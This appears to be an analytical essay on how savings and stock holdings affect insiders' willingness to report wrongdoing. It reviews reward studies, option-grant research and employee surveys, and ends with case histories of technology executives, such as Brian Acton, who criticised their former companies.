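Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, found a better way to isolate the effect of money. They collected more than 5,000 whistleblower lawsuits filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. During that time, three appeals-court rulings increased the amount a whistleblower could expect to receive, either by raising damages or penalties or by improving her bargaining position in settlement talks. Each ruling came from a randomly selected panel of three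 judges and applied only to the district courts in one region. The researchers could therefore compare courts covered by a ruling with courts where the incentives had not changed.

Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits where the rulings applied. The new cases don't seem to have been weaker, since the Department of Justice investigated for 36.5% longer and companies settled a slightly higher share of them. Whistleblowers were also no less likely to raise the matter inside the company first. But the data cover only people who eventually sued, so they can't show whether bigger rewards changed how many problems employees raised and settled internally.

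The 6.9% effect is modest, perhaps because the rulings only somewhat increased a reward that was already large. Dey and colleagues estimate the expected reward at about $140,000, roughly three years' pay for an ordinary employee. If insider A were certain to receive that sum, her expected cost of speaking would fall from 0.32 to 0.28. For C, who has $30 million, it would hardly change.

Larger awards could matter even to C. *Whistleblowing: Legal Provisions, Theory and Empirical Evidence* (Bigus and Momsen, 2023) reports that the SEC paid $564 million to 108 whistleblowers in 2021. The average of $5.2 million would more than replace C's $5 million stake. But a few very large awards can distort an average like this, and in 2023 a single whistleblower received $279 million. An insider also has to wait for the case to succeed, and she gets nothing if the conduct she exposes turns out to be legal.

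Rewards can both encourage and delay reporting. Because the reward is a share of the penalty, an employee who doesn't expect another insider to report first may earn more by letting the fraud grow. McCombs School of Business's *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes research in which oversized payouts discourage internal communication, so problems take longer to fix. Governments still have a strong reason to pay rewards. Leder-Luis, in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, estimates that $1.9 billion in settlements saved Medicare, the US health-insurance programme for older people, nearly $19 billion by deterring further overbilling.

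### What reporting costs an employee

How large a financial cushion a whistleblower needs depends on what happens to her after she reports. Dyck and colleagues found that 14 of the 17 employees in their sample had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different responsibilities. Larger studies differ on how long the financial damage lasts. The table compares the American whistleblowers whom Dey and colleagues followed with 92 British ones whom Kate Kenny and Marianna Fotaki interviewed. The British results are taken from a summary by Bigus and Momsen.

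| Outcome | American lawsuits | British interviews |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fired | More than one-third | 63% |
| Demoted | About 6% | 62% |
| Time before the next job | About 1 year | 3.5 years after a dismissal |
| Yearly financial loss | About $6,500 | About £24,800 |

Bigus and Momsen suggest that American laws against retaliation may explain the difference. The studies also used different methods. Dey and colleagues estimated people's income by comparing their neighbourhoods with those of similar colleagues, which could miss a loss that didn't force someone to move. Their figure for the time between jobs comes from only 89 people with profiles on a professional networking site, where successful people may be easier to find. People with bad experiences, by contrast, may have been more willing to talk to the British researchers.

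The American losses were concentrated among rank-and-file employees, who are the least likely to have savings. At $6,500 a year, lost income would take more than 21 years to use up the expected reward. Even the British loss would come to less than £250,000 over ten years. Someone with several million dollars in the bank could bear either loss. If lost earnings were the main deterrent, most rich insiders should therefore feel free to speak, but many of them stand to lose far more through their shares.

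### Stock options at companies accused of misreporting

Friebel and Guriev used a model to predict that a company with false accounts would give its staff a financial reason to keep quiet. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016), Call, Kedia and Rajgopal tested that prediction with 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 American companies accused of misreporting between 1996 and 2011. They measured the stock options that each company granted to its rank-and-file staff as a percentage of all its shares.

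| Companies | Options granted to rank-and-file staff |
|---|---:|
| Accused of misreporting | 2.49% of shares |
| Control companies | 1.62% of shares |
| Accused, and an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% of shares |
| Accused, and no employee blew the whistle | 2.44% of shares |

The first two rows fit the idea that companies use options to buy silence, and the last two suggest that this works. Among the accused companies, those without a whistleblower had granted 78% more options than those with one. Call and colleagues also found that companies granted more options while they were misreporting than in other years, so the pattern isn't just because some companies are always generous with options.

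Fortune (2017) put the increase during misreporting at 14%, much less than the gap of more than 50% between the first two rows. The 14% may be adjusted for other differences between the companies, which would then account for most of the raw gap.

Options are particularly sensitive to bad news. Suppose an employee has the right to buy shares at $45 when they trade at $50, which gives her a paper profit of $5 a share. Bigus and Momsen cite a study in which share prices fell by an average of 7.3% in the week after a whistleblower alleged that a company had manipulated its earnings. That fall would take the price to $46.35 and cut her profit by 73%, while a colleague who owned ordinary shares would lose only 7.3%.

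Across all kinds of allegation, the average fall was 2.8%, far smaller than the 20% drop assumed earlier. Even a fall of 7.3% would reduce D's utility by only 0.04 if all her shares were vested. So unless a disclosure does unusual damage, the risk of losing unvested shares, or of having the company cancel vested ones, should deter a rich insider from speaking out much more than the risk of a fall in the share price.

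The average employee in the study probably had very little at stake. The gap in option grants between companies with and without a whistleblower was about 1.07% of the shares. At a hypothetical company worth $1 billion with 4,000 staff, that would be options on $10.7 million of stock, or $2,675 per employee. If the share price rose by 50%, each employee would gain about $1,340. That seems too little to silence a worried accountant, unless the company gave most of the extra options to the few people who could expose the fraud. Totals for the whole rank and file can't show whether companies did this.

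### Sloan's objection and the rival explanations

In a published discussion of the paper, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan (2016) found the evidence intriguing but unconvincing. He called it "largely circumstantial" and "puzzling in several respects", and argued that further research had to rule out other explanations and learn more about employees' motives. At least three such explanations could produce the same figures without any attempt to buy silence.

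Misreporting inflates the share price, which makes options look more valuable to staff. A company might then pay them with options instead of cash for that reason. Comparing the company with itself in other years doesn't solve this problem, because the price is inflated only while the misreporting goes on.

Rapid growth could similarly lead to both generous options and false accounts. Young companies that are expanding quickly often grant options because they are short of cash, and investors expect them to keep reporting impressive results. Comparing them with control companies addresses this problem only to the extent that the controls are growing as fast and are as short of cash.

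The third possibility is that most staff believed the accounts. People who think their company is doing well are happy to take options, and they know of nothing to report. Staff at such a company would hold many options, and none would blow the whistle, even if no employee had knowingly kept a secret. Researchers could test this by checking when staff exercised their options and sold the shares. Those who knew about the fraud had reason to do so early, while those who believed the accounts had reason to wait.

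Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that increases in staff stock options went with more earnings management, or efforts to make profits look better than they otherwise would. Neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained the link. The earnings management involved changes to the business itself, such as cutting research to raise this year's profit, rather than adjustments to the accounts. The link was weaker where monitoring was close.

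Their result makes Call and colleagues' account somewhat more believable, because it suggests that options affect how ordinary employees behave. But an employee who delays a project to help meet a profit target may be doing nothing illegal and isn't necessarily hiding anything. The study also measured what companies did with their earnings, not whether anyone kept quiet about it.

### Pay gaps and loyalty

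Options might also reduce whistleblowing by making employees feel fairly treated. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder treatment disparity and employee whistleblowing*, studied American listed companies from 1992 to 2013. They found more external whistleblowing where the chief executive earned much more than the employees, and where the company treated outsiders, such as customers or the local community, better than its own staff. Two experiments supported the explanation that unfavourable comparisons make employees less loyal and therefore more willing to report.

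One of the researchers, Riki Takeuchi, told Lazarus (2025), in *Skyrocketing CEO pay can lead to huge corporate culture problems*, that perceived unfairness was the driving force. This suggests another possible explanation for Call and colleagues' figures. A company that shares its success widely may have fewer whistleblowers because its staff feel loyal to it, and they might stay quiet even if they could sell all their shares immediately. Near and Miceli's indebted employee would behave the same way.

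For a newly rich employee, the size of her fortune may then matter less than how it compares with other people's. An engineer with $5 million might feel lucky compared with her friends but underpaid compared with a founder who has $5 billion. The data stop in 2013 and mostly concern people with ordinary pay, so nobody knows whether resentment over a pay gap lasts once the lower-paid person is a millionaire.

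Qian and colleagues also found that pay gaps had a stronger effect where employees had better opportunities at other companies. Such opportunities work partly like a financial cushion, because they make dismissal less harmful. They didn't simply lead aggrieved employees to leave in silence, which is consistent with Rusbult and colleagues' finding that people with better alternatives were more inclined to object.

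### Why the evidence on cushions is stronger

The benefit study supports the claim that a financial cushion makes people more willing to report, and the options study links a stake in the company to silence. The benefit study is better evidence of cause and effect because state governments set unemployment benefits, so a company can't adjust them according to what it has to hide. Companies do choose how many options to grant. If Call and colleagues are right about why they grant them, the companies most worried about exposure will grant the most. Those companies probably faced a greater risk of whistleblowing to begin with, so a simple comparison could understate how much the options discouraged reporting. The rival explanations would make it overstate the effect, and the data can't show which error is larger.

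The court rulings on rewards provide some indirect causal evidence that a financial stake discourages reporting. An employee gets a reward only if she reports, but she may keep her stake only if she doesn't. Since larger rewards led to more lawsuits, larger stakes should lead to fewer, and loss aversion would make the stake's effect stronger than the reward's. But most people who sued under the False Claims Act were not choosing between a reward and a fortune in shares.

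A change in accounting rules may allow a more direct test. Around 2006, American companies had to start counting stock options as an expense, and many cut their option grants to ordinary staff. Companies that had relied heavily on options had to make bigger changes, for a reason unrelated to fraud. If having a stake keeps employees quiet, their tips about those companies should have risen in the following years compared with tips about companies that had never granted many options. Some companies replaced the options with restricted shares, so researchers would need to count those as part of the stake.

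## Surveys of who reports wrongdoing

Surveys that include silent witnesses as well as whistleblowers let researchers compare the pay, rank and job security of the two groups.

In 1984, Miceli and Near used data from a 1980 survey of US federal employees to test whether better-paid staff were more likely to report wrongdoing. They expected so, because these staff would depend less on the employer, but the results were equivocal. Vadera, Aguilera and Caza interpret the study more favourably in *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents*. They say Miceli and Near inferred from it that whistleblowers tended to have higher pay, more education and higher positions than people who saw wrongdoing and did nothing. Vadera and colleagues list pay among the factors with consistent effects, but in discussing those factors they cite no other study of pay. They do cite several later studies, including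 one by Miceli and Near, that found no link between reporting and rank, education or performance.

Even a firm link between pay and reporting would be hard to interpret, because some well-paid people report problems as part of their job. Miceli and Near found in 2002 that people who saw reporting as part of their role were more likely to do it. An internal auditor may earn more than a clerk and also report more because of her duties rather than her salary.

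### Rank, tenure and job security

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) is a meta-analysis of 193 correlations from 26 samples totalling 18,781 people. Vadera and colleagues cite it for the view that whistleblowers tend to perform well and hold more senior jobs. In a passage quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran suggest that older, longer-serving and more senior employees have the commitment and power to speak up instead of leaving. Money does not by itself give an employee that commitment or power.

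In the pooled studies, personal characteristics, the workplace and the type of wrongdoing were all more closely related to whether people said they would report than to whether they had reported, so a questionnaire that asks people to imagine a fraud may exaggerate how much these factors matter. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, warned against dismissing intentions altogether. Researchers often repeat that intentions don't predict behaviour, but according to Oelrich that claim lacks evidence, and hardly anyone had tested it since 2005.

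People seem to overstate how willing they are to report wrongdoing. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) cites an experiment in which only 9.4% of participants reported wrongdoing when they had the chance.

Vadera and colleagues conclude that long-serving employees are more likely to report wrongdoing internally and less likely to report it to outsiders, although several studies found no link. One reason they give is that newcomers have less invested in the organisation. That fits the idea that a stake in the organisation encourages private objections and discourages public ones. But long-serving employees also know the internal channels better, which may explain why they use them. Part of the evidence also comes from only 63 legal cases about wrongful dismissal.

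Job security comes closer to the financial protection that wealth provides. Brewer and Seiden (1998) used the same 1992 survey of federal employees as Kennedy and Anderson, and found that whistleblowers reported high levels of job security, commitment and satisfaction. Security may have made them willing to report. But the survey covered only people who still worked for the government, so it missed any whistleblowers who had lost their jobs. Those who remained may have felt secure because reporting had not harmed them.

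Somers and Casal (1994) surveyed 613 management accountants and found that those moderately committed to their organisation were the most likely to say they would report wrongdoing. People with little commitment may not care enough to report it, and very committed people may be slow to believe that their organisation has done wrong.

### Moral concerns among federal employees

Dungan and colleagues analysed a 2010 survey by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which invited 71,970 federal employees and received 42,020 replies. In the survey, 3,770 respondents said they had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. The main analysis compared 1,764 who had reported it to someone able to act with 1,312 who had told nobody, and left out those who had told only friends, relatives or co-workers.

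The researchers grouped related questions into 14 factors and tested them all together. The table shows how the odds of reporting changed with each extra point on nine of these factors. Some factors used four-point scales and others used five-point scales, so the changes in odds are only roughly comparable.

| Factor | Change in the odds of reporting |
|---|---:|
| Concern for people outside the organisation | +32% |
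| Understanding of the agencies that handle reports | +16% |
| Belief that the organisation is fair | +13% |
| Importance of bonuses, promotion and other benefits | No clear effect |
| Satisfaction with recognition and rewards | No clear effect |
| Fear of reprisal | No clear effect |
| Concern about loyalty | −12% |
| Importance of anonymity and protection | −15% |
| Doubts about the evidence or seriousness | −17% |

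Concern for other people had the largest effect. Loyalty mattered slightly less than doubts about the evidence or a wish for protection. Fear of reprisal was related to what people said they would do in the future but not to what they had done.

These results suggest a limited role for money of either kind. A cushion should work mainly by making reprisals less frightening, and a stake by making silence more rewarding. If fear and rewards don't distinguish people who report from people who keep quiet, changing them may not do much. In *A Word to the Wise*, Miceli, Near and Dworkin similarly conclude that threats of retaliation fail to discourage many whistleblowers and drive some of them to the media. They say employees who stay silent often believe nothing can or will be done, and savings wouldn't change that belief.

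Savings could increase reporting somewhat by making protection less important to people. Among the 3,076 people in the main analysis, 57% had reported wrongdoing. If savings lowered the importance everyone placed on protection by one point, and the link between that importance and reporting were causal, the share would rise to about 61%.

The result on fear may not apply directly to rich insiders, because the questions behind it were mostly about promotions, awards, training, appraisals and favours. The Board also asked about being suspended, demoted or fired, when savings would help most, but that question is not part of the factor. Fear of reprisal was also strongly correlated with loyalty (0.67), so the analysis may have attributed some of fear's effect to loyalty.

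According to Miceli and colleagues, the law usually protects public employees better than private-sector ones. A survey of people who might miss a bonus can't show how someone with $30 million at stake would behave.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Respondents described their values after they had decided whether to report, and someone who had reported a manager might want to see herself as a person who stands up for others. To reduce this problem, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 American workers about their values and workplaces first, and only then whether they would report wrongdoing. Concern for others and loyalty were again the strongest predictors, and the only significant ones, but the workers were describing what they intended to do, and the sample was small.

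The same workers expected different things to influence their colleagues. They rated protection from reprisal, fear of reprisal and fairness highest, while concern for others came ninth of 14 factors and loyalty eleventh. People who assume that money frees insiders to speak may also be giving self-interest too much weight.

Seniority had a small effect. In the paper's *Supplementary Material*, each step up in supervisory status raised the odds of reporting by 9%, or by 12% after further adjusting for how often the wrongdoing occurred and what it cost. Years of service and education made no clear difference. Dungan and colleagues contrast their seniority result with Kennedy and Anderson's finding that senior staff report less, but the two are compatible because Kennedy and Anderson also counted employees who had seen nothing.

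Most of the 1,764 whistleblowers reported only through the government's own channels. Of the 359 who went to outside bodies, including unions, the police and the press, 272 had also reported internally. Neither moral concerns nor the importance of benefits predicted who reported externally. Employees who thought their organisation was fair, or who had learned about their rights there, were more likely to report only internally.

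### Ethics surveys and AI company staff

Surveys of the wider workforce suggest retaliation is common. BriefGlance's *A Third of US Workers Fear Retaliation for Reporting Misconduct* (2026) describes a survey in which 22% of American employees had witnessed misconduct and 33% feared retaliation for reporting it. It also cites the 2023 Global Business Ethics Survey, in which 46% of whistleblowers said they had experienced retaliation. These figures combine managers with junior staff, so they can't be used to tell whether seniority or pay makes people more willing to report.

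The 46% is close to the 50% chance of retaliation assumed for the four invented insiders. But retaliation against those insiders meant losing the whole stake, while an employee who complains of retaliation may have lost only a good assignment. The chance of forfeiting unvested shares is therefore probably below 46%.

There is much less evidence from AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit, developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

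*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports, based on interviews, that many current and former insiders at leading AI companies don't know, understand or trust the internal reporting systems. One insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Wealth would be little help against exclusion from meetings or interesting projects, and even a rich employee could lose a lot of money if she kept her job but received a smaller share grant. This is early evidence based on a few people's expectations, though, and people with complaints may have been more willing to give interviews.

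University of Manchester researchers report in *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* that workplace culture keeps engineers from acting on risks they recognise. They plan a larger survey to test this.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) sets out companies' answers about who can receive a report under their own policies, with options including managers, board members, legal departments and public authorities. The institute also asked whether former employees had fewer channels or weaker protection than current ones. These answers can show what a policy promises, but not whether staff trust it.

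Those staff can be hard to reach. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. If employees at secretive companies are less willing to answer surveys, the results will make the industry look more open than it is.

Even a successful survey may be too small to isolate the effect of wealth. If 300 people replied and 22% had witnessed misconduct, only 66 could say whether they had reported it. Splitting them into a richer and a poorer half leaves 33 in each. If 65% of one half and 50% of the other had reported it, the difference could easily be due to chance.

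### Pay is not wealth

None of these surveys records household wealth. The 175 variables that Dungan and colleagues used do not include pay. The closest question is the one Rusbult and colleagues asked about having enough money to last through a job search.

Pay and rank are poor measures of wealth, especially at a company whose shares have risen quickly. Two engineers may each earn $300,000 a year, even though one has sold $8 million of shares and the other joined last spring with student debts. A question about salary would put them in the same group. A director on $500,000 with a large mortgage may need her next pay cheque more than either engineer.

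Seniority also affects what people see, so a high reporting rate among senior staff may reflect clearer evidence or more serious cases. Every survey relies on people to admit that they kept quiet, and even a few who falsely claim to have seen nothing can distort the results. If 1% of the 34,463 federal employees who said they had seen no wrongdoing had in fact seen it and kept quiet, the reporting rate in Dungan and colleagues' analysis would fall from 57% to 52%.

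A better survey would ask how many months the respondent's household could live without their salary, and what their vested and unvested shares are worth. At a small company, an exact answer could identify an early employee with an unusually large holding. Asking for broad ranges would protect that employee better, but the top range might put people with $10 million together with people with $200 million.

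## Technology executives who criticised their companies after cashing out

Surveys rarely cover wealth, but the fortunes of well-known technology executives are roughly public. Several of these executives have criticised the companies that made them rich, though their cases don't prove that wealth makes insiders more willing to speak out. The table lists five of them and two less senior critics, Frances Haugen and Tristan Harris. The wealth figures are estimates from different dates.

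| Person and role | Left | Wealth secured | Given up by leaving | First prominent criticism | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Acton, co-founder of WhatsApp | September 2017 | $6.9 billion | $850–900 million in unvested shares | March 2018: urged people to delete Facebook | Funded the rival app Signal |
| Chris Hughes, co-founder of Facebook | 2007 | Nearly $500 million | None known | May 2019: called for Facebook's break-up | Lobbied regulators, who sued in 2020 and lost in 2025 |
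| Sean Parker, first president of Facebook | 2005 | Over $1 billion | None known | November 2017: said Facebook exploited human psychology | No reply from Facebook to the BBC |
| Chamath Palihapitiya, head of user growth at Facebook | 2011 | Large, but not public | None known | November 2017: said social media was damaging society | Softened his criticism a month later |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher at Google | May 2023 | Part of a $44 million sale, plus ten years' pay | None known | May 2023: warned about the dangers of AI | Campaigned for regulation |
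| Frances Haugen, product manager at Facebook | May 2021 | Cryptocurrency gains of unknown size | Not public | September 2021: leaked internal research | Testified to the US Senate |
| Tristan Harris, design ethicist at Google | Around the end of 2015 | Not public | Not public | 2013 inside Google, 2016 in public | Co-founded a campaign group |

Acton is the only one of the seven known to have given up hundreds of millions of dollars by leaving.

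### Brian Acton's cushion and stake

Acton and Jan Koum founded the messaging service WhatsApp in 2009. They disliked advertising and charged users about a dollar a year instead. In February 2014 they agreed to sell the company to Facebook for $4 billion in cash, about $12 billion in Facebook shares, and another $3 billion in shares that would vest over four years (Facebook 2014).

Facebook's *Prospectus Supplement* (2014), which let WhatsApp's former owners resell their Facebook shares, lists Acton as holding 39.7 million. They were worth $3.2 billion at the time, consistent with the estimate of at least $3 billion that Fortune (2014) reported before the sale of WhatsApp closed. Acton was about to give roughly a tenth of his shares to a charitable foundation and was free to sell the rest.

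His stake was a separate grant of 12.6 million shares, initially worth about $1 billion, which Facebook promised him on condition that he stayed (Facebook, 2014). When he resigned in September 2017, 55% of the shares had vested, but the price had more than doubled, so the remaining 45% were worth almost as much as the whole grant had been at first.

Press reports differ on how much Acton gave up. Fox Business' *WhatsApp co-founder calls himself 'sellout' for $22B Facebook deal* gives $850 million, while Program on Negotiation's *Negotiation in the news*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, gives about $900 million. Which figure fits the vesting schedule depends on whether Acton was still formally employed on 15 November, when another 5% vested.

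| Last day of employment | Unvested shares | Approximate share price | Value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mid-September 2017 | 5.68 million | $170 | $966 million |
| Just after 15 November 2017 | 5.05 million | $178 | $899 million |

Both published figures are therefore about right, and if anything slightly low.

The same check suggests that Koum, whose grant was twice as large, left later than April 2018, the date given by Program on Negotiation. It also says he gave up about $400 million, but in April 30% of his shares were still unvested, and they were worth more than $1.2 billion. The $400 million fits much better with a departure after 15 August, when only 10% remained unvested, and CBS News' *WhatsApp co-founder* puts his exit in August. If he left then, he stayed for two more vesting dates worth roughly $900 million, although he already had about $9 billion. He may also have wanted an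 orderly handover.

Acton's sacrifice was small relative to his wealth. He kept $6.9 billion and gave up about 12% of what he would have had by staying another 14 months. On the logarithmic scale that is a loss of 0.12, slightly less than the 0.15 that insider C would suffer by losing her $5 million stake. Under Tversky and Kahneman's formula, which counts only the dollars lost, his loss would be about 20 times as painful as D's. His decision fits the logarithm better, but one person's choice is weak evidence, and he may have cared about privacy far more than most people do.

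### How Acton came to speak

Acton first argued inside the company against Facebook's plan for WhatsApp to carry targeted advertising. He proposed charging users a tiny amount per message once they had used up a free allowance, and Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, replied that it wouldn't scale, according to Privacy International's *WhatsApp founder deletes Facebook and tries to atone*. But neither founder confronted Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, about how the partnership had turned out. Program on Negotiation reports that they thought they were fighting a losing battle and wanted to stay on good terms with him.

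A clause in the founders' contracts released all their shares early if Facebook imposed new ways of making money on WhatsApp. Acton tried to use it when he left, but gave up when Facebook threatened to fight. He also decided against a settlement, partly because Facebook had asked him to sign a nondisclosure agreement, Fox Business reports.

That refusal is the clearest sign that wealth helped Acton to speak. He had already lost the $850–900 million by resigning, so speaking out meant giving up only what a settlement would have paid him, and nobody has published that figure. With almost $7 billion, he could easily turn it down. But people with far less have done the same. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook fired in 2020, refused about $64,000 in severance because it came with a non-disparagement clause.

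Acton left quietly. Six months later, in March 2018, the press revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, and he wrote on Twitter that it was time to delete Facebook. Meyer (2018), in *WhatsApp Co-Founder, Who Made Billions from Facebook, Says It’s Time to #DeleteFacebook*, described him as one of many people saying so. Facebook's shares had already fallen by 11%, so silence would have done little to protect the value of any he still owned.

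In an interview with Forbes that September, Acton called himself a sellout and said he had sold his users' privacy. He also said that Facebook "isn't the bad guy". Sherman (2019), in *WhatsApp Co-Founder Brian Acton Repeats Call to Delete Facebook*, reports that he told Stanford students in 2019 that he had 50 employees and his investors to think about, and that as a minority shareholder he lacked the power to refuse the sale.

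### The money behind Signal

A month before his tweet, Acton had helped launch a foundation for Signal, a free encrypted messaging app. The foundation's initial funding was $50 million, according to *Signal Foundation* (moxie0, 2018), a post by the app's creator, Moxie Marlinspike. Until then, Signal had employed an average of 2.3 full-time developers and never more than seven people in all.

The foundation's tax return for 2019, reproduced in Siviq's *Signal Technology Foundation*, records this money, often described as a donation, as a $105 million interest-free loan from Acton, its founder, due in February 2068. Because the loan charges no interest, the accounts value the eventual repayment at about $30 million and treat the other $75 million as a contribution. Acton also kept control of the foundation as its only member, with the sole right to elect its directors.

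The loan came to about 1.5% of his fortune. It let him pay for the kind of product he had wanted WhatsApp to be, which he could not have done by resigning or objecting.

### Why the founders spoke when they did

These former Facebook executives spoke long after the decisions they criticised. Parker and Hughes each waited twelve years after leaving, and Palihapitiya waited six. Hughes had sold his shares seven years before he spoke. Acton spoke soon after he resigned, but four years after he agreed to sell WhatsApp. By the time they spoke, none of them could change those decisions from inside the company.

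Hughes, Parker, Palihapitiya and Acton all spoke out between November 2017 and May 2019. Hughes had sold his shares in 2012, the year Facebook listed, when Parker and Palihapitiya could also begin to sell. Acton had his billions by October 2014. If money had freed them to speak, we would expect them to have spoken soon after they got it. Something that affected all four at once explains the timing better than their separate fortunes do.

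Distance may have changed their minds. If Kennedy is right that promotion makes insiders identify with an organisation, people who leave have less reason to excuse its faults. According to ProMarket, Hughes's views began to shift in 2016, as racist and nationalist posts spread on Facebook. He had left nine years earlier, so the posts probably mattered more than the distance. He still took another three years to make his views public. Friendship can keep a person quiet even when he has no money at stake, and in *It's Time to Break Up Facebook* (2019), Hughes recalls visiting Zuckerberg at home in the summer of 2017 and hugging Zuckerberg's wife goodbye.

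Parker gave two accounts of what he had known. In Axios' *Sean Parker unloads on Facebook*, he says he wasn't sure he had understood the consequences of a network with billions of users. But he also says that its creators consciously exploited a weakness in human psychology, "and we did it anyway." The first account suggests that he learned something later, while the second suggests that he knew at the time and that distance made it easier to admit.

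Acton's change of mind is also hard to date. In 2014 he told a Stanford audience that Facebook understood privacy and security, but the sale had not yet closed and he stood to receive more than $3 billion from it.

The third explanation is that criticism had become popular. South China Morning Post's *‘God only knows what it’s doing to our children’s brains’* notes that Parker spoke soon after Facebook admitted selling election advertisements to a Russian firm. By the time of Hughes's article, a survey cited by ProMarket found that 40% of Americans favoured antitrust action against Facebook and 15% opposed it. Morris (2019) wrote in *‘Unprecedented and Un-American’* that Hughes was joining many other critics.

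This fits the timing best, but the founders weren't necessarily following fashion. The scandals revealed new information that could have changed an honest person's mind. Public anger also raises the chance that an objection will succeed (*p* in the earlier inequality), which is a good reason to speak. Money may have helped by removing an obstacle, but it doesn't explain why they all waited until the end of 2017.

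Palihapitiya's case shows that pressures other than money can restrain a critic who has already cashed out. He told a Stanford audience that he felt tremendous guilt about the tools he had helped to build. When the press reported his remarks in December, Facebook replied that he had left six years earlier and that the company had changed since. Within days he wrote that he thought Facebook was a force for good. He ran his own investment firm and did not need Facebook's money, but he still had friends at the company.

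Hinton differs from the founders because he spoke out as he left Google. In 2013 Google paid $44 million for the small company he had formed with two students. He has said that he wanted several million dollars to provide for a son with learning difficulties, and that an academic salary would not have been enough. He had that financial security for a decade before he resigned.

Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about the danger of AI while he was still at Google, after recent systems convinced him that machines might surpass people much sooner than he had thought. He said he left so that he could speak without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly. That sounds more like courtesy to an employer than fear of losing money. He was also 75 and ready to retire. Public concern about AI was rising too, and thousands of people had signed an open letter a few weeks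 earlier calling for a pause in development.

### Two critics of lower rank

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 and worked on a team that dealt with election misinformation. Before she left in May 2021, she copied thousands of pages of internal research, which she gave to the SEC and the Wall Street Journal. That October she told the New York Times that she would be fine for the foreseeable future because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time.

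This is the most direct evidence in any of these cases that having savings helped. Her money also came from outside Facebook, so she had no reason to feel she owed it to the company. But she said this after going public, and being able to live on her savings afterwards doesn't show that they led her to speak. She also had free legal help from Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit, which would have reduced how much money she needed.

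In 2013, Harris, a product manager at Google, wrote a long slide presentation arguing that the company had a duty not to exploit people's attention. He shared it with a few colleagues, and it spread to thousands. Google let him work on the problem as a design ethicist, but he saw little change in its products and left after about two years. He resembles the doubters in President Johnson's administration, whom colleagues tolerated and then discounted.

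Google bought Harris's start-up in 2011 for an undisclosed sum, so he may have had some savings. But he objected while he still had a salary, and years before the billionaires did. He had compared smartphones to slot machines on American television before Parker made a similar point about small hits of dopamine in November 2017.

### Five critics out of how many?

Like other collections of case histories, this list leaves out everybody who said nothing. Suppose that 500 people left technology companies with more than $10 million each, and five of them (1%) criticised their former employers in public. Whether 1% is high or low depends on the rate among people who left with less. The table uses a hypothetical figure of 5,000 for the size of that group.

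| Critics among 5,000 poorer leavers | Their rate | The rich leavers' rate of 1% is |
|---:|---:|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | Five times as high |
| 50 | 1% | The same |
| 100 | 2% | Half as high |

The five famous cases are equally compatible with all three rows. Five is also so few that chance could produce that number with any underlying rate among the rich from about 0.3% to 2.3%.

Fame distorts the count further. A newspaper will report that a billionaire regrets his invention, but a former support engineer who writes about similar regrets on her blog may have only forty readers. If the press covered every rich critic but only one in ten of the others, the rich would seem ten times as outspoken even if both groups spoke out at the same rate.

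WhatsApp is a rare case where a real group can be counted. Acton said it had about 50 employees at the time of the sale. At least two people who worked there have publicly regretted the sale, Acton and the former chief business officer Neeraj Arora, who did so in 2022. That is about 4%, higher than the invented 1%. But WhatsApp has no obvious poorer group for comparison, because the sale enriched many of their colleagues too, and Facebook's prospectus lists at least three other people or families with shares worth more than $200 million each.

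Silent executives are also hard to classify because they may speak out years later. Instagram's founders, Kevin Systrom and Mike Krieger, left Facebook in September 2018. CBS News reported that they gave no reason, although the Wall Street Journal described clashes with Zuckerberg. A count made that year would have classed Systrom as silent, but in 2025 he testified in court that Zuckerberg had starved Instagram of resources.

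Researchers could make a fairer comparison between people who did the same jobs at Facebook but joined at different times. An engineer hired in 2009 could have made many times as much from her shares as one hired in 2013. Researchers could list everyone in both groups who had left by 2017 and search for their public criticism, including blog posts that newspapers didn't cover. The groups would still differ in age and closeness to the founders, but the comparison would include people who stayed silent.

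### Did late criticism change anything?

Acton's call to delete Facebook had no visible effect on its size. Its monthly users grew from 2.13 billion at the end of 2017 to 2.32 billion a year later. WhatsApp did not show advertisements until 2025, but the founders' resistance while they worked there may have contributed to the delay as much as anything Acton said later. His money had a more definite effect. Signal spent $38 million in 2024, and the Siviq figures for that year still show his loan on its books.

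In January 2018, two months after Parker and Palihapitiya spoke, Facebook changed its news feed to favour posts from friends and family. The company was under pressure from many sources, so their influence on the change is unclear. Documents Haugen later released included warnings from Facebook's own researchers that the change had rewarded angry and divisive posts.

Hughes campaigned to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Facebook. He visited about a dozen lawmakers and officials, including some at the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, according to The New York Times' *Inside Chris Hughes’s campaign to break up Facebook*. The Commission sued Facebook in December 2020 and asked a court to order the same separation. Others had argued for this before Hughes, and he may have added more publicity than substance.

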